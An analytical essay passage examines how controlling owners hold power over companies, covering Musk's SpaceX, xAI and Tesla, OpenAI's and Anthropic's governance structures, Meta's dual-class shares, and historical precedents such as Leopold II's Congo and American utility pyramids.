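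On 13 May 2026, the shareholders asked Delaware's Supreme Court to revive the suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). If they lose, they can try again in Texas, but Tesla has adopted the 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits there. A 3% stake is currently worth more than $30 billion, far more than the pension funds that sued own, so they might never get a ruling on whether xAI's staff, chips and ideas should have been Tesla's.

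### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

Musk has combined the companies in which he has the most power. xAI bought X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The second deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, and neither had public shareholders whose approval he needed.

The purchase also made later transfers of money much easier. In 2025 Starlink and related services earned about $7.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, while the AI business lost $1.2 billion by the same measure, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*. If SpaceX had lent Starlink's earnings to a separate xAI, a court could have treated the loan as a conflicted deal with Musk on both sides. Once xAI was inside SpaceX, spending those earnings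 on AI became an ordinary decision about which division should grow, which courts rarely interfere with.

This is a lawful and common way to run a company, and the investment in AI may pay off. But it lets a controller avoid many of the rules on self-dealing by merging his companies. The merger is the last point at which outsiders can easily challenge the price.

### What investors bought in June 2026

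SpaceX planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million new shares to the public at $135 each. At the listing valuation of $1.77 trillion, these shares would give investors roughly 4% of the company but less than 1% of the votes, because the new Class A shares carry one vote each and Musk's Class B shares carry ten.

Musk had 84.3% of the votes before the sale and expected to have about 83.6% afterwards. Press reports put his share of the votes between 80% and 85%. Estimates of his share of the company's value range from 42% to 45%. The higher figure comes from *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

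Musk could sell nearly all of his SpaceX shares and still choose most of the board. The company's charter lets Class B shareholders elect a majority of the directors for as long as any Class B shares exist. People other than Musk were due to hold about 479 million of these shares after the offering. If they keep them, he can outvote them with slightly more than 479 million, less than 4% of the company. This assumes that the shares he sells convert to ordinary Class A shares, as they do at most dual-class companies. Without this separate right to elect directors, a controller with ten votes a share usually needs at least 9.1% of the company, more than twice as much.

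Only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive and chair, so in practice he would have to vote for his own dismissal. Eight months earlier, he had told Tesla's investors that they should be able to fire him.

SpaceX is a Texas company and uses the state's 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf. At the listing valuation, a shareholder or group would need about $53 billion worth of shares to sue, or about 70% of what the company planned to sell in June. The offering included up to 56 million shares for small investors in Germany, France, Spain and four other European countries. Together, those shares would make up about 0.4% of the company, roughly a seventh of the threshold. SpaceX's rules also send shareholders' disputes to private arbitration, which the SEC's staff had discouraged until the previous September.

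SpaceX also disclosed dealings with Musk's other companies, including its purchase of $131 million of Tesla Cybertruck pickups. An inflated price would have cost Musk money, since for every $10 million SpaceX overpaid, he would have lost about $4.5 million through his SpaceX shares and gained about $2 million through his Tesla shares. But the purchase could still have helped Tesla at SpaceX's expense if SpaceX didn't need the trucks. Tesla's deliveries fell from 1.8 million cars in 2023 to 1.6 million in 2025, according to Thesis9's *Why Did Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Their Merger?* (2026). An outside shareholder can't judge the purchase without knowing what SpaceX uses the trucks for, and has few ways to find out.

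### The argument over permanent control

SpaceX defends these terms by arguing that long-term control lets it pursue projects that investors might otherwise abandon before they pay off. Starlink is probably the best evidence for this. SpaceX had to launch thousands of satellites before the network could earn much, and by 2026 it had about 9,600 in orbit and Starlink was funding its other businesses. But SpaceX built Starlink as a private company, so its success is weaker evidence about whether impatient public shareholders would have stopped it.

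Pension funds objected to the terms. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel applied their doubts about founder control to SpaceX's charter. The charter explicitly lets Musk take for himself any business opportunity presented to the company. Tesla's shareholders are suing Musk for allegedly taking one such opportunity, but SpaceX's shareholders gave up the right to bring that claim when they bought their shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel think Musk could also sell himself a large part of SpaceX's assets at a price that favours him.

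The arrangement could also outlast Musk, who was 54 at the time of the offering. If he died or became incapacitated, his votes would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his shares. SpaceX didn't disclose who those people are, so even someone who admires Musk might have no opinion about them.

SpaceX promised not to remove Musk, but he made no promise about how much time he would spend there. His absence has already been a problem at Tesla. Bebchuk and Kastiel point to the months he spent away from the company while buying Twitter and later while running DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

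All this was public before the sale, and investors still paid $75 billion. As a group they had bargaining power, because SpaceX needed their money. In 2025 its operations brought in $6.8 billion in cash, about a third of the $19.6 billion it invested. In the first three months of 2026, it invested $16.7 billion, while its operations brought in only $1 billion. But no single investor could use this power, because if one fund had demanded better terms, others would probably have bought the shares instead.

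The offering doesn't show which investors wanted Musk to run SpaceX without interference and which disliked the terms but expected the shares to rise. Both groups waived most of their legal protection while SpaceX still depended on their money, and an automated company might not depend on investors in this way.

### Mars and the question of private ends

Musk's pay at SpaceX includes one billion shares, which would be worth $135 billion at $135 a share. They vest only if the company reaches targets for its market value and a million people live in a colony on Mars, which is Musk's best-known personal ambition.

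One could argue that the colony is therefore not a private end. Unlike the co-owners who pay for the Moon monument, SpaceX's investors could read about the Mars goal before they bought shares. They also have a weaker complaint than eBay had against craigslist, because they chose to invest in a company that rewards its chief executive for colonizing Mars.

A colony could also make money, since SpaceX would presumably sell the transport and perhaps the communications and machinery. A court that accepted Philip Wrigley's concern for his neighbours as a business reason would probably accept this one.

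Even if his co-owners agree with the goal of a colony, the award gives Musk a financial reason to spend more on it than they would want. By a rough calculation, the billion shares would raise his stake from about 45% to 49%. A 45% stake in a company worth $100 is worth $45, and so is a 49% stake in a company worth $92. If the colony were the only remaining condition for the award, he would come out ahead as long as it cost shareholders less than about 8% of the company's value, or around $140 billion at the listing valuation. The other shareholders would lose money and also own a smaller share of the company.

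The market-value targets limit this problem, because Musk gets nothing if he spends so much on Mars that the company falls short of them. Once SpaceX is safely above the targets, they no longer limit his spending on Mars. The calculation also leaves out his desire for the colony itself, which may matter more to him than the shares.

The Mars mission is therefore best seen as a shared purpose whose budget one person sets. Spending on Mars is what investors paid for, up to the amount they could reasonably have expected. Spending beyond that amount belongs to the second grade of private ends, where the controller steers a company that others partly own.

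The colonists might have more to worry about than the shareholders do. A million people on Mars would need imported equipment for a long time, possibly from a single company. Whoever controlled that company could have more power over them than any employer has over a company town on Earth. That kind of power is the third grade of private ends. The award does not specify what rights the colonists would have.

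### Why the Tesla merger failed

On 20 October 2026, during a SpaceX earnings call, Musk confirmed that Tesla and SpaceX were considering a merger. Both companies confirmed in filings that week that their boards had each formed a special committee of independent directors (Law360, *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*). Musk called a merger "a good idea" but described himself as "a conflicted party" and stayed off both committees. Chittum (2026) put the combined value at about $3.5 trillion, which would have made this the largest merger in history (*The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*).

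Most analysts expected SpaceX to buy Tesla and pay with its own shares. Tesla's shareholders would then have moved from a company where Musk has a fifth of the votes to one where he has a majority. One estimate gave him 56% of the votes after a merger. The share counts in SpaceX's prospectus suggest that his share of the votes could have been closer to three-quarters if SpaceX had issued only shares with one vote each. In either case, Tesla's shareholders would have lost the power to remove Musk from control of the company's robots.

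They had two protections against this. Their committee could refuse, and according to Musk, the merger also needed the support of a majority of all Tesla's shares, so not voting would have had the same effect as voting no. If Musk's own fifth counted, he would have needed another 30% of all shares from the 80% held by others. If only half of those other shares were voted, three-quarters of the votes cast would have had to support him. If 70% were voted, about 54% would have been enough.

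Musk called this "quite a high hurdle". Tesla had cleared a similar one in June 2024, when holders of 63% of all its shares approved the move to Texas. That vote cost them nothing immediately, but in a merger they would have wanted a good price. Nejat Seyhun, a finance professor at the University of Michigan, told Chittum that he expected some resistance if SpaceX offered no premium over Tesla's share price, but none if it offered a premium of 20% or more.

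The talks ended on 7 December 2026. Tesla said the committees had failed to agree on terms, including each company's valuation, and SpaceX mentioned "price and other terms" (ABC News, *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation*, 2026). Both boards dissolved their committees. Tesla's shares fell about 10% that day to $368.12. The analyst Dan Ives thought Tesla's shareholders needed a price above $475, about 16% more than the share price before the announcement.

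Thesis9 reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said the idea had come from SpaceX and that Tesla's committee could refuse it because Musk lacks voting control of Tesla. If Luria is right, this is a rare case of independent directors stopping something a powerful chief executive openly wanted.

SpaceX's refusal to pay more is much weaker evidence of independence. If SpaceX had offered terms that shifted an extra $100 billion from its own shareholders to Tesla's, Musk would have lost about $45 billion through SpaceX and gained about $20 billion through Tesla. SpaceX's committee may have been protecting its outside shareholders, but its refusal also protected Musk from a net loss of about $25 billion. In the SolarCity deal, he owned the same fraction of both companies, so he had no such interest in the price.

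As far as outsiders know, Tesla's committee also objected to the price, not to the concentration of power. If SpaceX's shares had risen a little more during the autumn, the two sides might have agreed. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report that investors and advisers expected Tesla's shareholders to want a premium of about 20%. That premium would go to shareholders and do nothing for anyone else who might be affected by one person controlling the rockets, satellites, AI and robots.

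Governments may have had some influence. Analysts at William Blair suggested that the committees expected trouble from regulators, partly because SpaceX is a major defence contractor and Tesla does a lot of business in China. Neither company has confirmed this. A government worried about defence secrets could object even to a merger that antitrust law allowed.

Musk can still bring the companies closer without a merger. According to Thesis9, they are working together on Terafab, a chip-making project valued at $16.8 billion, and engineers already move between them. Contracts and hiring don't normally need a shareholder vote. The December filings don't prevent new merger talks, and a former Tesla executive thought a deal might be possible in about six months.

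### Machines that still need people

Neither company is close to running its own production with machines alone. Tesla had not deployed its Optimus robot outside its own premises by December 2026, and Musk has promised to produce it in volume in 2027. He told shareholders that month that he expects the robot to bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long term, but most of the company's revenue still comes from cars. Tesla runs a driverless taxi service with Cybercab vehicles in Austin and Dallas.

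SpaceX is just as dependent on people. According to Fortune, its president said in December that its skilled tradespeople, such as welders, earn more than newly hired engineers. Companies seldom pay that much for work they can automate. SpaceX's engineers and welders could still delay the Mars programme by leaving, although competition for their skills has so far affected their pay more than it has affected Musk's plans.

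SpaceX also needs government licences to launch rockets and use radio spectrum, and its prospectus lists delays in getting them among the main risks to the business. Licensing therefore gives officials power over the company that doesn't depend on its shareholders and would remain if Musk bought everyone else out. But SpaceX is the US government's main launch provider, so officials who grounded its rockets would disrupt the government's own satellites and missions.

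These companies can't show how an owner would behave without workers, investors or licences. They do show what happened to each check while all three were still in place:

| Check | At Tesla | At SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Changed an outcome when they refused the merger terms | Also refused, but in line with Musk's financial interest |
| Shareholder votes | Approved the 2025 pay plan and the move to Texas; the merger never reached a vote | Musk decides almost every vote |
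| Power to dismiss the chief executive | Available but unused | Waived, because only Musk's own class of shares can remove him |
| Claims over business opportunities | Still undecided after two years | Waived in the charter |
| Lawsuits on the company's behalf | Dismissed in Delaware, and in Texas they require 3% of the shares | Require 3% of the shares, or about $53 billion at listing |
| Investors' refusal to provide money | Not tested recently | Not used, since investors paid $75 billion |
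| Workers' refusal | No sign that it has changed Musk's plans | No sign that it has changed Musk's plans |
| Government licences | Apply to driverless cars | Apply to launches and spectrum, but untested against a serious misuse of control |

The only check that clearly changed an outcome was at Tesla, where Musk lacks a majority. That gives him a reason to start future projects at SpaceX instead, where he would own more than twice as large a share of anything built and no other shareholder could remove him. He told Tesla's investors in 2024 that he might build AI and robots elsewhere, and xAI's move into SpaceX has given him a place to do it. Tesla's shareholders can refuse to sell him their company, but they can't easily stop him from building large numbers of robots at SpaceX.

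## OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: three other ways of holding control

Musk controls SpaceX because he holds most of its votes. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with his AI business, have instead given an outside body the power to choose most or all of the board. Meta's founder can also outvote everyone else, but the company listed on the stock market in 2012, so there is a much longer record of how he has used that power.

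### The staff who overruled OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit's board controlled the business. The board had to put the mission of AI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' profits. Microsoft invested about $13 billion without getting a vote on the board.

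On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder had the legal power to reverse this. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

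The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Whatever the employees' reasons, the directors could not run an AI laboratory without researchers.

Workers are usually seen as a check on the person in charge, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees helped undo the board's dismissal of the chief executive by threatening to resign. A company with few employees might therefore have a stronger board, because mass resignation would be less of a threat. Suppose the directors of a company with 20 employees and a million AI agents dismiss its chief executive. If the directors control the passwords and the agents accept their authority, production continues and the dismissal stands. If the chief executive controls the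 passwords, she can lock the directors out and keep the factories running while they go to court.

This is an inference, since no such dispute has happened. It suggests that control over the AI systems would replace the staff's loyalty as the deciding factor. A cloud provider might also settle the dispute by cutting off one side, but a company with its own data centres and power stations would have no such provider.

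### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise the use of charitable assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object. After talks with both offices, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

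OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them, however small its shareholding becomes.

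The attorneys general attached conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the Foundation can demand safety measures, including stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

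Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied such arrangements with Idan Reiter, doubts that much has changed. He told Gioino that Altman chose the current board and that the Foundation's directors are not really more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask for looser conditions if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

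The conditions still go beyond what most companies face, and the attorneys general clearly influenced who controls OpenAI. They could do so because OpenAI started as a charity. If a robot company had always been an ordinary business, its owner could reorganize it without asking them.

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose through a private lawsuit. He had co-founded the nonprofit and given it about $38 million, and he accused Sam Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026, and OpenAI's new structure remained in place (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

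Musk also owned a competing AI company, which would have gained from a serious defeat for OpenAI. His accusations could still be true. But a case on this scale costs so much that the people able to bring one will often be rivals or very large investors, whose interests may differ from the public's.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form Delaware introduced in 2013. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

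Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in a public offering that closed on 20 November 2026, so about 24,100 shares would be enough (Anthropic, 2026). By comparison, SpaceX's shareholders need roughly $53 billion worth of shares to bring a derivative suit.

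Shareholders would find it much harder to win a suit than to qualify to bring one. Delaware law protects a public benefit corporation's directors if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. People the company harms can't bring such a suit unless they own enough shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this corporate form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone but shareholders, and presents the trust as a way to fill that gap.

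The public benefit corporation may even give a controller more freedom. The judge in the craigslist case objected to philanthropy inside an ordinary business corporation, and Delaware had no public benefit corporations until three years later. The law now counts artistic, cultural and scientific benefits as public benefits. A controller who founded her company with the stated purpose of building a monument on the Moon would have a stronger defense against her co-owners than Craig Newmark had. If she owned all the shares, only she could sue over the company's purpose.

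She could also drop the company's public-benefit purpose. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, and CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let it choose some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who advised on the design, describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trust now elects four of seven.

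Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, states that under the new arrangement a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Ordinary Class A shareholders divide the other 49.9%.

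| Who | Right to profits | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| Founders' company (Class F) | None | Decides most general votes and elects the other three directors |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | None | Vote on certain limited matters |
| Public and other ordinary shareholders (Class A) | Yes | Share 49.9% of general votes |
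| Amazon, Google and other business partners (Class N) | Yes | Almost nothing |

Anthropic warns Class A shareholders in its filing that they can seldom change the result of a vote. One exception is when most of the founders can't agree. The founders' share then follows the split among Class A votes, so Class A shareholders decide the result. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

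Like the Ford family's 40% of the votes at Ford, the founders' 50.1% doesn't depend on how many shares they own, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of general votes.

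Giving shares to charity would weaken one of the usual restraints on the founders, which is that they bear part of the company's losses. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's arithmetic, a decision worth $100 million to the founders would leave them worse off only if it cost Anthropic more than $5 billion, compared with $1 billion before the donations. This overstates the danger if they care as much about the charities that receive their shares as about their own money. The four directors whom the trust elects could also vote against the decision.

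### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's investors may be able to change the rules the trust depends on. In June 2026 Gioino reported that a supermajority of them could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried considered this power a strength. He and Reiter had studied Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000 under an agreement that let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. Unilever couldn't easily remove these directors, and they chose their own successors.

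In 2021 these directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights. Fried thinks guardians who know investors can dismiss them will avoid such confrontations.

But a trust that gives way whenever investors strongly object protects the public only when safety costs investors little, so it would be least useful for decisions like withholding a very profitable model.

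The power to overrule the trust also seems to have moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October version of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. The investors Fried was counting on in June now have little say.

Giving employees a formal vote turns the kind of power OpenAI's staff used in 2023 into a legal right. The vote's value depends on how many employees there are and how independent they feel. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI with less and less human help. If that let Anthropic operate with 50 people, employee consent would come only from 50 people management had chosen to keep.

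### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management, whether by removing a director against management's wishes or by blocking a decision. Departing trustees praised the company's leaders when Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026. Anthropic's most public conflict, over the Pentagon's use of its models, was between management and the government.

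The trustees may have agreed with management, or they may have won arguments in private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the possibility that reading the founding agreement would show that the trust had no real power.

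One of the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, able to break most ties. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. The trust would probably have filled the seat sooner if it had expected a serious fight with management.

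The trustees also have limited means of supervising the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They mainly choose directors and give advice. Two of the four trustees named in October had joined since June. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees appoint fellow trustees for one-year terms, renewable without limit, but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

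Suppliers may have more influence over Anthropic than the table of votes shows. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, nearly all without votes, but Anthropic depends on outside companies for chips and data centres. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, mostly on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts set conditions for financing and for what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay. He found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to put pressure on the company. Chip suppliers could not use such rights against an owner who made her own chips.

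### Meta's share price and Mark Zuckerberg's plans

Meta has no trust or foundation above it. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of the shares in 2025 and controlled about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Nobody can outvote him, so the remaining possible check is a falling share price, which may or may not make him change course.

In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg changed Facebook's name to Meta to show his commitment to the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Investors lost patience the following year, as revenue fell for the first time and spending rose. By early November 2022 the shares had lost more than three-quarters of their peak value, and Zuckerberg's own stake had fallen in value by roughly $100 billion.

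In October 2022, Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that held Meta shares, published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff costs by a fifth, reduce capital spending from about $30 billion to $25 billion a year, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts about two weeks later and another 10,000 in March 2023. Its workforce fell from about 86,000 at the end of 2022 to about 67,000 a year later.

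The table uses Meta's annual results. Reality Labs is the division that develops its headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds.

| Year | Operating loss at Reality Labs | Capital spending, whole company | Share price at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | $19.2 billion | $336 |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion | $32.0 billion | $120 |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | $28.1 billion | $354 |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $39.2 billion | $586 |
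| 2025 | $19.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $660 |

Altimeter got the staff cuts it wanted and part of the reduction in capital spending. Meta made no concession on the metaverse, where losses kept growing for three more years. Reality Labs lost about $84 billion from 2020 to 2025. Zuckerberg, who held a 13% stake, bore about $11 billion of that, and other shareholders bore about $73 billion. Meta cut around a tenth of the division's staff in January 2026 and moved money from virtual reality to smart glasses, long after its share price had recovered.

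Markets therefore seem to have restrained Zuckerberg's general spending more than his spending on the metaverse, the project he cared about most. The evidence that markets restrained him at all is mixed, because falling revenue would have given any owner a reason to cut costs. It is also unclear whether Zuckerberg was pursuing a private goal with the metaverse. He argued that it would become a large business, and with smart glasses he may still turn out to be right.

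A low share price could still put pressure on Zuckerberg even though nobody could vote him out. It reduced his wealth, and it reduced the pay of employees who received part of their salary in shares and might leave for a competitor. It did not cut off Meta's funding, because the company's operations brought in about $50 billion in cash in 2022. In an automated company with few employees, the pressure through staff pay would disappear, leaving only the owner's concern for her own wealth.

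Zuckerberg's spending on AI has since far exceeded his spending on virtual reality. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell 11% in a day after it warned that its spending would grow much faster in 2026. Three months later it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from $72 billion, and the shares rose. Investors' objections evidently hadn't changed Meta's plan, and the shares may have risen because its results were good.

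The new spending may give investors more power over Zuckerberg than they had in 2022. Meta's operations brought in about $116 billion in 2025, and its forecast spending for 2026 would use up nearly all of that amount or exceed it. By October 2026 the company was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI, KSL reported. Investors can refuse to buy new shares even if they can't win a vote, though SpaceX's investors had the same option in June and still bought.

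### How far a few cases can take the argument

Fried and Reiter found only three businesses that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the first two, the guardians lost when they used that power. The three are not a random sample, because the founders who chose such structures, and their aims, were unusual. Even if they were a random sample, two failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

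OpenAI and Meta are single cases, but each disproves a general claim. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, so the right to appoint and remove managers isn't always enough to control a company. Meta's founder cut a fifth of his workforce after the share price collapsed, even though nobody could outvote him, so secure voting control doesn't make every owner indifferent to investors.

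Both results depended partly on employees, who threatened to leave OpenAI and whose pay at Meta was tied to the share price. An owner who needed only a few employees could more easily ignore both kinds of pressure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California relied instead on their legal authority, which automation wouldn't remove.

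## Past cases in which governments ended concentrated ownership

Governments have sometimes used their legal authority to remove a controlling owner's power altogether. Belgium took the Congo from its own king, and other governments broke up groups of companies in the United States, Japan and Israel. South Korea tried milder reforms, and its largest groups kept growing. None of these owners had automated production, but some controlled a larger share of a national economy than any American company does today.

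### Leopold II's Congo

In 1885 the major powers recognized King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium. The Belgian parliament had no say in how he ran it. In 1891 and 1892 he declared nearly all the land, and everything that grew on it, to be state property. He kept part of the land for himself and gave companies exclusive rights to other parts. According to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, the state collected 2% of the profits of the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, and Leopold held a majority stake in both.

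The companies made each man in their areas deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. In one district this took ten days out of every fourteen. Armed sentries took relatives hostage and whipped or killed people who delivered too little.

Most of the profits from King Leopold's private domain paid for construction projects in Belgium, according to AfricaMuseum's *Museum history*. He planned a museum of the Congo, a world school, a congress centre and Chinese pavilions. He is probably the closest historical match to an owner who wants a monument on the Moon. The buildings themselves harmed nobody, but he paid for them by violently forcing people to work for him.

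Nobody knows how many people died, because the first census was taken only in 1924. AfricaMuseum's *The viewpoints of the museum* puts the population loss at hundreds of thousands, possibly several million. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate of 10 million, which some later demographers consider far too high.

Leopold needed a great deal of labour in the Congo, but this gave the workers almost no leverage. The rubber companies recruited sentries from other parts of the country because they would be more willing to attack the villagers, and killed or replaced chiefs who wouldn't cooperate. In July 1902 they imprisoned 44 chiefs in the area around a single rubber post. Refusing to work restrains an owner only if she can't force people to work. Leopold needed thousands of armed men to force them, but an owner with obedient police robots would not.

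Outside pressure ended Leopold's rule of the Congo Free State. E. D. Morel, who worked for a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships brought rubber from the Congo and returned with guns and ammunition. Missionaries published accounts of the violence, and in February 1904 Britain released a report by its consul, Roger Casement. Leopold appointed his own commission, which condemned the system in 1905. He offered reforms the next year, but Britain's foreign secretary declared in 1907 that the Free State had lost its moral right to exist.

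Belgium was the obvious successor because it had lent Leopold money in return for the right to annex the territory. Its lower house voted for annexation by 83 to 54 in August 1908, and Belgium took over in November, less than five years after Casement's report. Leopold got a good price, with Belgium accepting the Free State's debts of 110 million francs and promising 45.5 million for his building projects. Belgium also let him decide how to spend another 50 million from the Congo's budget on projects there.

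Forced labour continued under Belgian rule, especially during the world wars. Lowes and Montero found lasting damage when they compared people living just inside and just outside the old company borders, which followed river basins rather than differences between local peoples. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, those inside had less education, less wealth and worse health. Lowes and Montero also interviewed 520 people in a nearby town about their ancestral villages and found that chiefs in the former company areas were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected.

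Morel could infer what was happening in the Congo from shipping records because the Congo traded with the rest of the world. A company that made its own weapons and used its own metal would leave far less evidence in such records.

### American utility pyramids

Many American business groups of the 1930s were pyramids of companies, like the one through which the Van Sweringen brothers controlled their railroads. If each owner holds a fraction *c* of the company below, a family with *n* layers of companies controls assets worth 1/*c*ⁿ times its investment. At 50% a layer, a $1 billion investment gives the family control of $4 billion with two layers and $16 billion with four. If 20% is enough for control because small shareholders rarely vote, those figures rise to $25 billion and $625 billion.

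*The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) traced the ownership of more than 2,700 companies between 1926 and 1950. It found 26 business groups in 1932, which together held about half of the assets of all non-financial companies. The Morgan group alone had revenues equal to 6.5% of American GDP. In electricity, 19 groups controlled 90% of the generating companies by 1930.

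Most groups used less extreme pyramids than was mathematically possible. Controlling stakes averaged about 70%, which let an owner with $1 billion control about $4 billion through four layers. In 1932, half of the groups had no controlling family at the top. So although a small number of people controlled much of the economy, not every group was controlled by one person pursuing private ends.

Utility groups gave small power companies engineers, managers and cheaper finance. The groups could also exploit state price regulation, which typically let a utility charge customers its costs plus a fixed rate of profit. If a group sold one of its own utilities $6 million worth of engineering for $10 million, the utility's customers eventually paid the extra $4 million. State regulators had little power over a holding company based elsewhere. Fiduciary duty would have done little to protect the customers,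 since they weren't shareholders.

The third-largest utility group, built by Samuel Insull, collapsed early in the Great Depression. Its companies had supported one another financially, so they failed together. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, whose "death sentence clause" let a group keep only utilities that were on one connected network and in one industry, such as gas or electricity. The group could have at most two layers of listed companies.

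In a 1938 message to Congress, President Franklin Roosevelt went beyond concerns about prices and warned that people should not let private power grow to "a point where it becomes stronger than their democratic state itself". He considered the existing antitrust laws inadequate.

Congress also began taxing dividends that one company paid to another. The tax applied at every step up the pyramid, so at an illustrative rate of 10%, a dividend passing through three steps would lose 27% of its value. A parent company could avoid the tax by owning more than 85% of the company below. But with stakes that large, an owner with $1 billion could control less than $2 billion of assets, even through four layers.

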